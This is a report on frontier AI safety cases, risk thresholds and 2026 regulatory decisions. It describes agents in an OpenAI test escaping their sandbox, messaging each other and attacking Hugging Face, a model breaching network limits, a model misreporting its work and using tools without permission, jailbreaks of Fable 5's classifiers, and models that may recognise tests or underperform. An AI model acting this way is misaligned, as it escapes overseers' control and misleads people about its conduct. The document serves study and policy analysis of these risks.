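Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, has estimated how much reassurance a developer could realistically obtain. He considered an AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically all mental work, and took 0.25 per cent as an acceptable limit on the total risk of existential catastrophe from one company. He gave about a 15 per cent chance that the model's design, its behaviour in tests, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned would all look good. Even then, he thought he might put the chance of scheming at around 3 per cent.

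Reducing the chance that the AI is unsafe from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent would take further evidence that is about 13 times as likely to appear if the AI is safe as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1). A 3 per cent chance equals odds of 3 to 97, and dividing those odds by 13 gives 3 to 1,261, or about 0.24 per cent.

| Likelihood ratio of the further evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
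| None | 3% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.77% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.31% |
| 13 to 1 | 0.24% |

The further reassurance might come from control, meaning safeguards that would stop even a scheming AI from doing serious harm. Greenblatt thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that control could not achieve a fourfold improvement without making the company uncompetitive, and perhaps a 40 per cent chance that it could not achieve a tenfold one on the same terms. According to the table, even a tenfold improvement would fall slightly short of his limit.

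Evaluation awareness makes a ratio of 13 to 1 especially hard to reach by testing. If a scheming AI had a 10 per cent chance of recognising every test in a set, it would pass them all at least 10 per cent of the time. A clean result would then be at most 10 times as likely from a safe AI as from a scheming one, however many tests of that kind the developer ran. The same limit applies to faults that are invisible to every test.

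These are one researcher's judgements about events that have never happened, and experts have a poor record with such estimates. Greenblatt himself expected estimates of scheming to depend heavily on what people believed before they saw the evidence. Someone who initially thought scheming very unlikely could reach 0.25 per cent with much less evidence. The calculation is more useful for showing what a safety case must contain. If a developer claims a risk below 0.25 per cent, a reviewer can ask what the starting estimate was, which evidence lowered it, and by how much.

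Greenblatt also wrote that a developer might have an 80 per cent chance of building a safe AI without being able to tell whether it had succeeded. He put the chance that a company could make a strong enough safety case below 20 per cent if such an AI arrived within four years. Yet he didn't want the more responsible companies to stop on their own, because less careful ones would carry on. That reason wouldn't apply to a regulator with authority over all the companies, though it would still apply between countries.

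### The complaint from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues focus more on how AI researchers build safety cases than on superintelligence. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. It therefore does not explain why the test results should apply outside the test, which is the step Yudkowsky and Soares doubt most.

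They also criticise AI researchers who imply that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for the safety of weak models. They think these matter more as models become more powerful. They want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the model's retirement. They sketch one for two dangers: a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer would record what it did in development, at release and afterwards, and who accepted the remaining risk.

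A safety case based on design decisions would give a regulator evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as which material the developer left out of the training data. It would help less with hidden aims. Aircraft engineers can argue from their design decisions because they have tested the underlying theories for decades, but an AI developer can document every choice it made in training and still not know what aims the training produced.

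The same difficulty affects how Feakins and colleagues treat the OpenAI and Apollo study. They suggest that the developer may accept the scheming that remains after training as a residual risk. In Britain a risk owner may accept such a risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But the developer has to know roughly how large the risk is, and a measured rate below 1 per cent doesn't establish that if the models recognised the tests.

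### What a regulator could conclude

If the before-and-after argument holds in full, test results alone can never be a sufficient safety case for an AI able to overpower people. A regulator could reject a case based only on test results without estimating the chance of disaster, and passing more tests of the same kind wouldn't change that decision. The main difficulty would be recognising the last model that is still unable to overpower people, particularly if a model could deliberately underperform on capability tests. The argument wouldn't rule out approving a model that is clearly too weak to be dangerous, because its safety case wouldn't depend on its aims.

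If instead the argument holds only in part, early evidence still counts, but for less. The regulator would then need the developer to list the differences between the tests and real use, and to explain why each is harmless. A regulator could also test Barak's view. If lessons carry over from one model to the next, developers should be able to forecast how often each new model will misbehave before they measure it. A series of accurate forecasts would be good evidence for the next step, although the series couldn't include a model with a real opportunity to take over. A badly wrong forecast would be a defeater.

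If the argument fails altogether, advanced AI is like other technologies whose weaker versions are a fair guide to stronger ones. A clean record would still be limited evidence. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 comparable deployments without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that a model met Clymer and colleagues' example limit of 0.1 per cent. The developer would therefore still have to base most of its confidence on reasoning, and the regulator would still have to judge that reasoning.

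## Approvals, halts and withdrawals of frontier AI systems

In 2026 people had to make such judgements about real frontier models, and most of those people worked for the companies that had built the models. The main exception was the US government, whose order stopped a model three days after its release.

### The order against Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including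 classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests.

Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable 5 depended on these safeguards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities. The company also said that somebody probably would eventually find one.

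A clean record of that length is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If testers had spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three, people with their skills might still find one as often as once every 1,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 equally skilled outsiders trying for ten hours each would succeed about ten times in total.

On the day of the release, the head of AISI's red team, Xander Davies, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. His team had obtained harmful answers within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's claim was still true because AISI did not yet have a universal jailbreak, but it no longer looked likely to stay true for long.

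Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive telephoned the Treasury secretary about this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House then asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei declined.

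On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in America or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. When it later tested this claim, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

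One possible argument for releasing Fable 5 was that its safeguards would block dangerous requests. Amazon's report was a defeater for that argument, for at least one kind of request. The report did little to weaken another possible argument, that Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this second argument, but Anthropic ran them itself with a great deal of money at stake, and they cover only what Amazon happened to extract. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was a more serious challenge, because a universal jailbreak would expose abilities that weaker models lack.

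Anthropic's other objection was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every model has them. That is a good objection to a rule that any jailbreak leads to a recall. But a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, and Anthropic had itself described Mythos as exceptionally dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought the government had simply taken the company at its word.

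Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Outsiders can't compare this with the government's view, because the order gave no specific reasons.

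The lack of stated reasons also made people suspicious of the government's motives. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security caution. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which is some evidence that the motive was caution.

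According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Export controls were poorly suited to the danger because they apply to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to keep the model running for Americans, the order would have let an American criminal use the same bypass.

### How the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If attempts were independent and 1 per cent got through, someone making 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts might attract its attention. The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and gives little information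 about unreported ones.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

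The department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments Anthropic published are mostly about later models. It promised to give the government earlier access for testing, assign staff to help, report serious jailbreaks quickly and pay for joint research.

The case for Fable 5 itself had therefore changed very little in 18 days. Officials may have acted on an alarming report and then learned that the flaw was small, or they may have dropped a valid objection in return for more cooperation. The first explanation seems more likely if CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the only evidence that it did is Anthropic's summary of its opinion.

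Unlike most refusals, the halt had visible drawbacks, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already had users. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

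METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

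OpenAI had relied on a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to keep the agents from doing harm. The attack was a decisive test of the argument that the sandbox would do this, and the argument failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI accepts that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

A reviewer could have found a weakness in the argument before July, because the safety of the test depended partly on its result. Whether the sandbox would hold depended on how good the model was at hacking, and OpenAI was running the test to find that out.

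Afterwards OpenAI stopped research work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then restarted it in stages, with tighter restrictions. In August it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule under which staff are expected to pause work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

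Despite the improved containment, a model in training got past the network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This breach was far smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI recognised it quickly. But as Butler and Finelli found with software bugs, fixing the faults that have already appeared doesn't show how many remain.

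### A danger that OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. At the "High" level, the company may not release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

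On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had Critical abilities in hacking. It applied its strictest controls to Astra from then on, and much of the work on the model had to wait for more secure environments. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had these abilities, but it acted because its tests could no longer support the claim that Astra lacked them. Of all the decisions in 2026, this one most resembles ONR's request for more work on the Rolls-Royce fuel route, although OpenAI was reviewing its own model.

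By 1 September OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had taken less than four weeks to replace an inability argument with one based on safeguards.

In August, OpenAI also admitted that the safety rules it was applying were out of date and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI may have had good reasons for new rules, but outsiders can hardly judge whether Astra met a standard while OpenAI is revising it.

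On 28 September, after the release, AISI published results from a simulation in which it tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This shows that preventing such attacks depends more on the classifiers with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't show how often the released version would carry out such attacks, because that version has the classifiers.

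### The model OpenAI did not release

Also on 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

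OpenAI based this decision on test results, and bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model may behave well because it has recognised the test, but that possibility doesn't excuse bad behaviour. OpenAI also didn't need to know how much deception is acceptable in general, because it could compare the new model with one already on sale.

The decision is weaker evidence that a company would give up a valuable product for safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. His explanation is plausible, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI also still had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

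OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. If one of them passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a reviewer should ask how many versions OpenAI tried and whether it used those tests to choose among them. Stanovsky and colleagues' warning about revising a model until it passes would apply to that result.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

In late September OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

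Some of the recommendations address weaknesses that had already caused trouble. Developers should try to break their own sandboxes, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and set up alerts that stop a run automatically. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which they would stop. The systems that grade a model during training should not see its written reasoning, in case the model learns to hide what it is doing.

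The guidelines also call for staff to write down their dissents, and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz thought full compliance would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would have let the board and members of the technical staff refuse approval too. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

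Mowshowitz seems right to doubt that the list is a safety case. A developer could follow every recommendation without stating how much risk remains or why the precautions are enough. Feakins and colleagues made a similar complaint about a published AI safety case, though OpenAI has at least moved towards the early start they want.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. This requirement could make researchers think about danger before each experiment, but it could also produce many routine approvals. The Nimrod's safety case shows what can happen when people treat approval as paperwork.

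The account of 18 November divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and use by the public, with a safety review before each new stage. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's aims, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the system. OpenAI has also cut off live internet access during frontier training.

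OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. A successful escape shows engineers a gap, but a failed attempt is less informative because a model with hidden aims might not try its hardest. The account also doesn't make clear who outside the research teams has to agree to decisions, and says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them.

David Robinson used to lead the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. After leaving, he wrote that the company was not achieving the level of care he thought necessary as it went from one launch to the next, as Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports. He wanted the slow planning and layers of backup that nuclear plants have. This is one person's opinion, but he had seen how OpenAI's staff put together its evidence, which few outsiders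 can do.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion and still fault the reasoning. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

Anthropic and AISI disagreed more sharply over Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic emphasised that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, while AISI emphasised how far it had got in a few days. A reader who saw only Anthropic's account would have been more reassured.

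On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what each will do. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

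Apollo's task is the closest of these to a review of a safety case, because it starts from stated claims. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

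The fourth claim supports the other three. If models could hide such reasoning, its absence from the records of training, testing and internal use would be much weaker evidence. Apollo could therefore find the case insufficient by refuting the fourth claim alone, without catching a model doing anything wrong.

Six people from Apollo will work on this for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

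In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say these terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

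Employees often know where the evidence is weak, and an assessor who can speak only to approved staff may miss that knowledge. The published terms cover access and reporting, and don't mention any power for the assessors to stop a training run or a release.

### Who can lawfully stop a model

As of December 2026, no general law in the EU, the United States or Britain required a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model, though some authorities could act after a release.

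| Place | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | Evaluate a model, require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses |
| United States | Commerce Department | Use export controls to cut off foreign nationals |
| American states | Attorneys general, through the courts | Seek penalties for breaking state law, or ask a judge to order a halt |
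| Britain | No body with a specific power over frontier models | AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation |

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission its powers, which it has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Of the powers in the table, these are the closest to a regulator's power to withdraw a medicine. But a developer can release a model without first persuading the Commission that it is safe, so the Commission has to find the problem and justify its demand.

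California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't let anyone reject a framework because its reasoning is poor.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with both the Californian and the European law. It covers released models, but it covers models used inside the company only when they might get round human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a regulator that looked mainly at released models could have missed the year's most serious failure.

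In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had earlier asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's safeguards. That condition resembles a demand for an adequate safety case, but in such a lawsuit the state has to persuade the judge that a halt is justified. Some commentators also doubted that the request was compatible with the right to free speech.

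Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. OpenAI has also proposed international technical standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), these are not meant as a system for licensing or approving models, and each government would decide whether to write them into law.

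AI companies have sometimes asked for stronger oversight. OpenAI wants global standards to help decide when development should slow down or stop. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said voluntary frameworks may need to become widely required standards, possibly with outside auditors or governments involved. Anthropic protested against the Fable 5 order, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. If a standards body had no power to block releases, it could publicly judge a safety case insufficient, but the developer could still release the model.

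### How little six decisions can show

The main decisions of 2026 to hold back or halt a frontier model make a short list.

| Decision | Who judged | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Mythos from the public | Anthropic | No adequate safeguards |
| Bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | A bypass found in outside testing |
| Pause training in August | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face, and doubts about Astra |
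| Restrict Astra's hacking abilities | OpenAI | Tests that could not rule out Critical abilities |
| Halt training for 11 days in September | OpenAI | A breach of containment |
| Drop GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Worse results than its predecessor in internal tests |

In five of the six cases, a company made the decision about its own model. No outside regulator in these cases read a safety case before release and refused it, so they don't directly test whether a regulator could do that well. The Mythos and Astra decisions show that people inside a company can act on a gap in the evidence before an accident, but those people had access that a regulator might not have.

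Nobody knows how many of the six decisions were right. GPT-6.1 Astra will never have a record of public use, and the records for the others cover only weeks or months. Fable 5's return doesn't settle whether the order against it was a mistake, because a few months of use is too short a record.

The list also leaves out every model that a company released without trouble and every doubt that a company overruled, so nobody can calculate error rates from it. Companies have more reason to publicise their pauses, which make them look careful, than the warnings they overruled. All six decisions concern only two developers, so they don't show how often other companies face the same choices or what they do.

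## Rules for deciding without a decisive test

OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a danger, and the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 after a report of one bypass. Whether such limited evidence justifies holding back a technology depends on how much people would gain, and how much they could lose, by going ahead.

### The gain against the loss

Let B be the gain from approving a technology now, L the loss if it causes a disaster, and p the probability that it does. Approval brings B and carries a chance p of losing L, so on average it is worth B − pL. That is positive only if

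p < B/L

If a disaster would also wipe out the gain, the exact threshold is B/(B + L), which is almost the same as B/L when L is much larger than B.

Suppose releasing a system this year instead of next would save 100 lives, and the worst accident it could cause would kill a billion people. L is then ten million times B, so the regulator should approve only if the chance of the accident is below one in ten million. The developer calculates a chance of one in a billion. But if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the argument-failure formula gives a floor of about one in a million. That is ten times the regulator's limit, and a more precise calculation based on the same argument would not lower the floor.

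If the developer instead releases the system only where it would save 10 lives and could kill at most 100,000 people, L is ten thousand times B. The threshold rises to 1 in 10,000, and the same argument passes easily. Limiting the release helps here because it reduces the loss far more than the gain. If both had fallen tenfold, the threshold would not have changed.

A regulator can apply this rule to a safety case without estimating p. It need only ask whether the developer's argument could support a figure below B/L. Agreeing on B and L is harder. Clymer and colleagues' example limit of 0.1 per cent fits the rule only if the benefit of going ahead is at least a thousandth of the loss from the catastrophe. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, the benefit would have to be equivalent to saving at least 1,000 lives. If someone treats the loss as infinite, the threshold is zero and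 no safety case can pass.

### What waiting is worth

B covers only the gain from approving now, because a regulator that refuses today can usually approve later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied how the option to wait affects irreversible decisions. An OECD account of cost-benefit analysis credits them and Claude Henry (1974) with the idea of quasi-option value, which is the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible step.

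In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain the concept with a two-period model. For example, a government could flood a valley to build a dam. Flooding now brings a guaranteed gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the dam has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a further 100, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 150 because the lost valley proves to have been precious.

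| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Flood now | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 60 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then flood | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 |
| Wait, learn the valley's value, flood only if it is low | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |

A planner who ignores the possibility of learning more compares 60 with 50 and floods the valley, while one who expects to learn the answer compares 60 with 80 and waits. The quasi-option value is 30, the difference between the second and third rows. In this model, flooding now is right only if the chance of the bad outcome is below 10/150, or about 7 per cent. This is the B/L threshold, with B counting only the first period's gain. An irreversible step can therefore still be right, but its immediate gain has to justify the risk.

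All this assumes that the government can learn the answer while it waits. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if people can learn only by going ahead, the case for taking at least a small step gets stronger. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies off California. But biologists can study whether a valley's plants have medical uses without anyone flooding it, and Fisher and Hanemann think that environmental decisions are more often of this second kind. Frontier AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can study a model's behaviour before its release, but they can't find out what millions of people will do with it without releasing it.

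A regulator may also wait for bad reasons. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions others will judge once they know the outcome, and finds that she limits or delays approval even when she expects no new information. A regulator who wants to delay should therefore be able to say what she expects to learn and by when.

### Approval as a series of tests

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when to stop testing a product. After each result, the tester updates the probability that the product is good. She approves the product if that probability rises above an upper limit, rejects the product if the probability falls below a lower limit, and otherwise runs another test.

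Wald's tester pays for the tests and makes the decision. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, divide these roles between a company, which pays, and a regulator, which decides. Their model contains a version of the B/L threshold, the belief at which the regulator would be indifferent if it had to decide at once. What happens next depends on who can commit to what:

- If the company chooses when to stop testing and the regulator can only say yes or no, the company stops as soon as the evidence reaches that threshold. The regulator never sees evidence better than barely good enough.
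- If the regulator can always ask for more, it sets a higher standard, because somebody else is paying. The company expects this and gives up sooner, sometimes on good products.
- If the regulator commits to a standard in advance, it does best to choose a somewhat lower one. The company then tests for longer before giving up, and both are better off than if the regulator had kept its options open.

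Henry and Ottaviani compare these arrangements to American drug regulation before 1938, after 1938 and after 1962. They find that when tests are expensive or delay does a lot of harm, society may do better under the first arrangement, despite its weak evidence.

Companies also know things about their products that regulators don't. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models a company that can test its product, submit it or abandon it. Companies with the most promising products and early results tend to submit first, while others test further or drop out. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard. If the model is right, a regulator should expect many of the cases it receives to be borderline.

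Both models assume that a bad product will tend to do worse in tests, but a bad AI that recognises tests may not. Such evaluation awareness limits how much any number of clean results can prove, so a regulator who started with enough doubt could test forever without reaching Wald's upper limit.

### An FDA for AI

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called for AI to go through an approval process like the one for drugs. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said on a podcast that a company can't sell a drug it has invented until it convinces the FDA, which costs around a billion dollars. He wants AI companies to do at least as much.

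Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well this would work. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The two support each other, since companies follow the regulator's rules on testing because they need its approval. But the system also depends on features of the drug industry that AI may lack:

- A drug is a fixed molecule. Developers and users can change a model through further training or by giving it new tools, and it isn't clear when it becomes a new product that needs a new approval.
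- An abandoned drug sits harmlessly on a shelf. An unreleased model can be stolen, so regulators might have to approve its training as well as its release.
- Drug reviewers know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. AI testers mainly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Bank regulators had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.
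- Developers might train models in secret or move abroad, although the huge amount of computing power involved could give them away.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug law took most of a century to develop, starting in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about enforcement. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development.

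Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the greatest obstacle may be the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Without them, it is hard for a regulator to approve a model, but if the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator can still refuse one by finding its safety case insufficient. Refusing every model on these grounds would amount to a ban, so a legislature that wanted an approval system would have to make sure that some realistic evidence could pass.

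Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, raised different objections in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026. He wrote that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too broad for one licensing body to handle. He also thought that such a body would concentrate too much power and face political pressure from the industry and its opponents. He would rather make companies disclose more about the most serious risks, pay government agencies to test for threats to national security, and set up a network of private organisations to check companies' safety claims.

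The objection about breadth is convincing against a body that licenses every use of AI, but less so against one that covers a short list of dangers. Ball's own proposal begins with such a list, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. His worry about political pressure is harder to answer, as the suspicions about the Fable 5 order show. But private checkers can only report that a company's claim is false, so somebody still needs the authority to act on the report.

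### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the probability of an AI catastrophe is too uncertain to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from a giant asteroid using physics and records of thousands of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. The median among forecasters with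 strong records on other questions was 0.38 per cent.

Those records don't show whom to believe about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent, so she overstates every risk smaller than that. Showing that she was worse than a perfect forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule.

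They also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial guess. In their view, anyone who wants to limit AI development should have to justify their estimate of the risk, and governments should choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk, but nobody can check that forecast either. By the same reasoning, policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

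The wide range of estimates also matters less if they all fall on the same side of the threshold. The median of 0.38 per cent is about 38,000 times a threshold of one in ten million. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object, as they do when they compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, that with such a low threshold any imagined catastrophe could justify stopping anything. They have a point if a regulator acts on every disaster somebody can describe.

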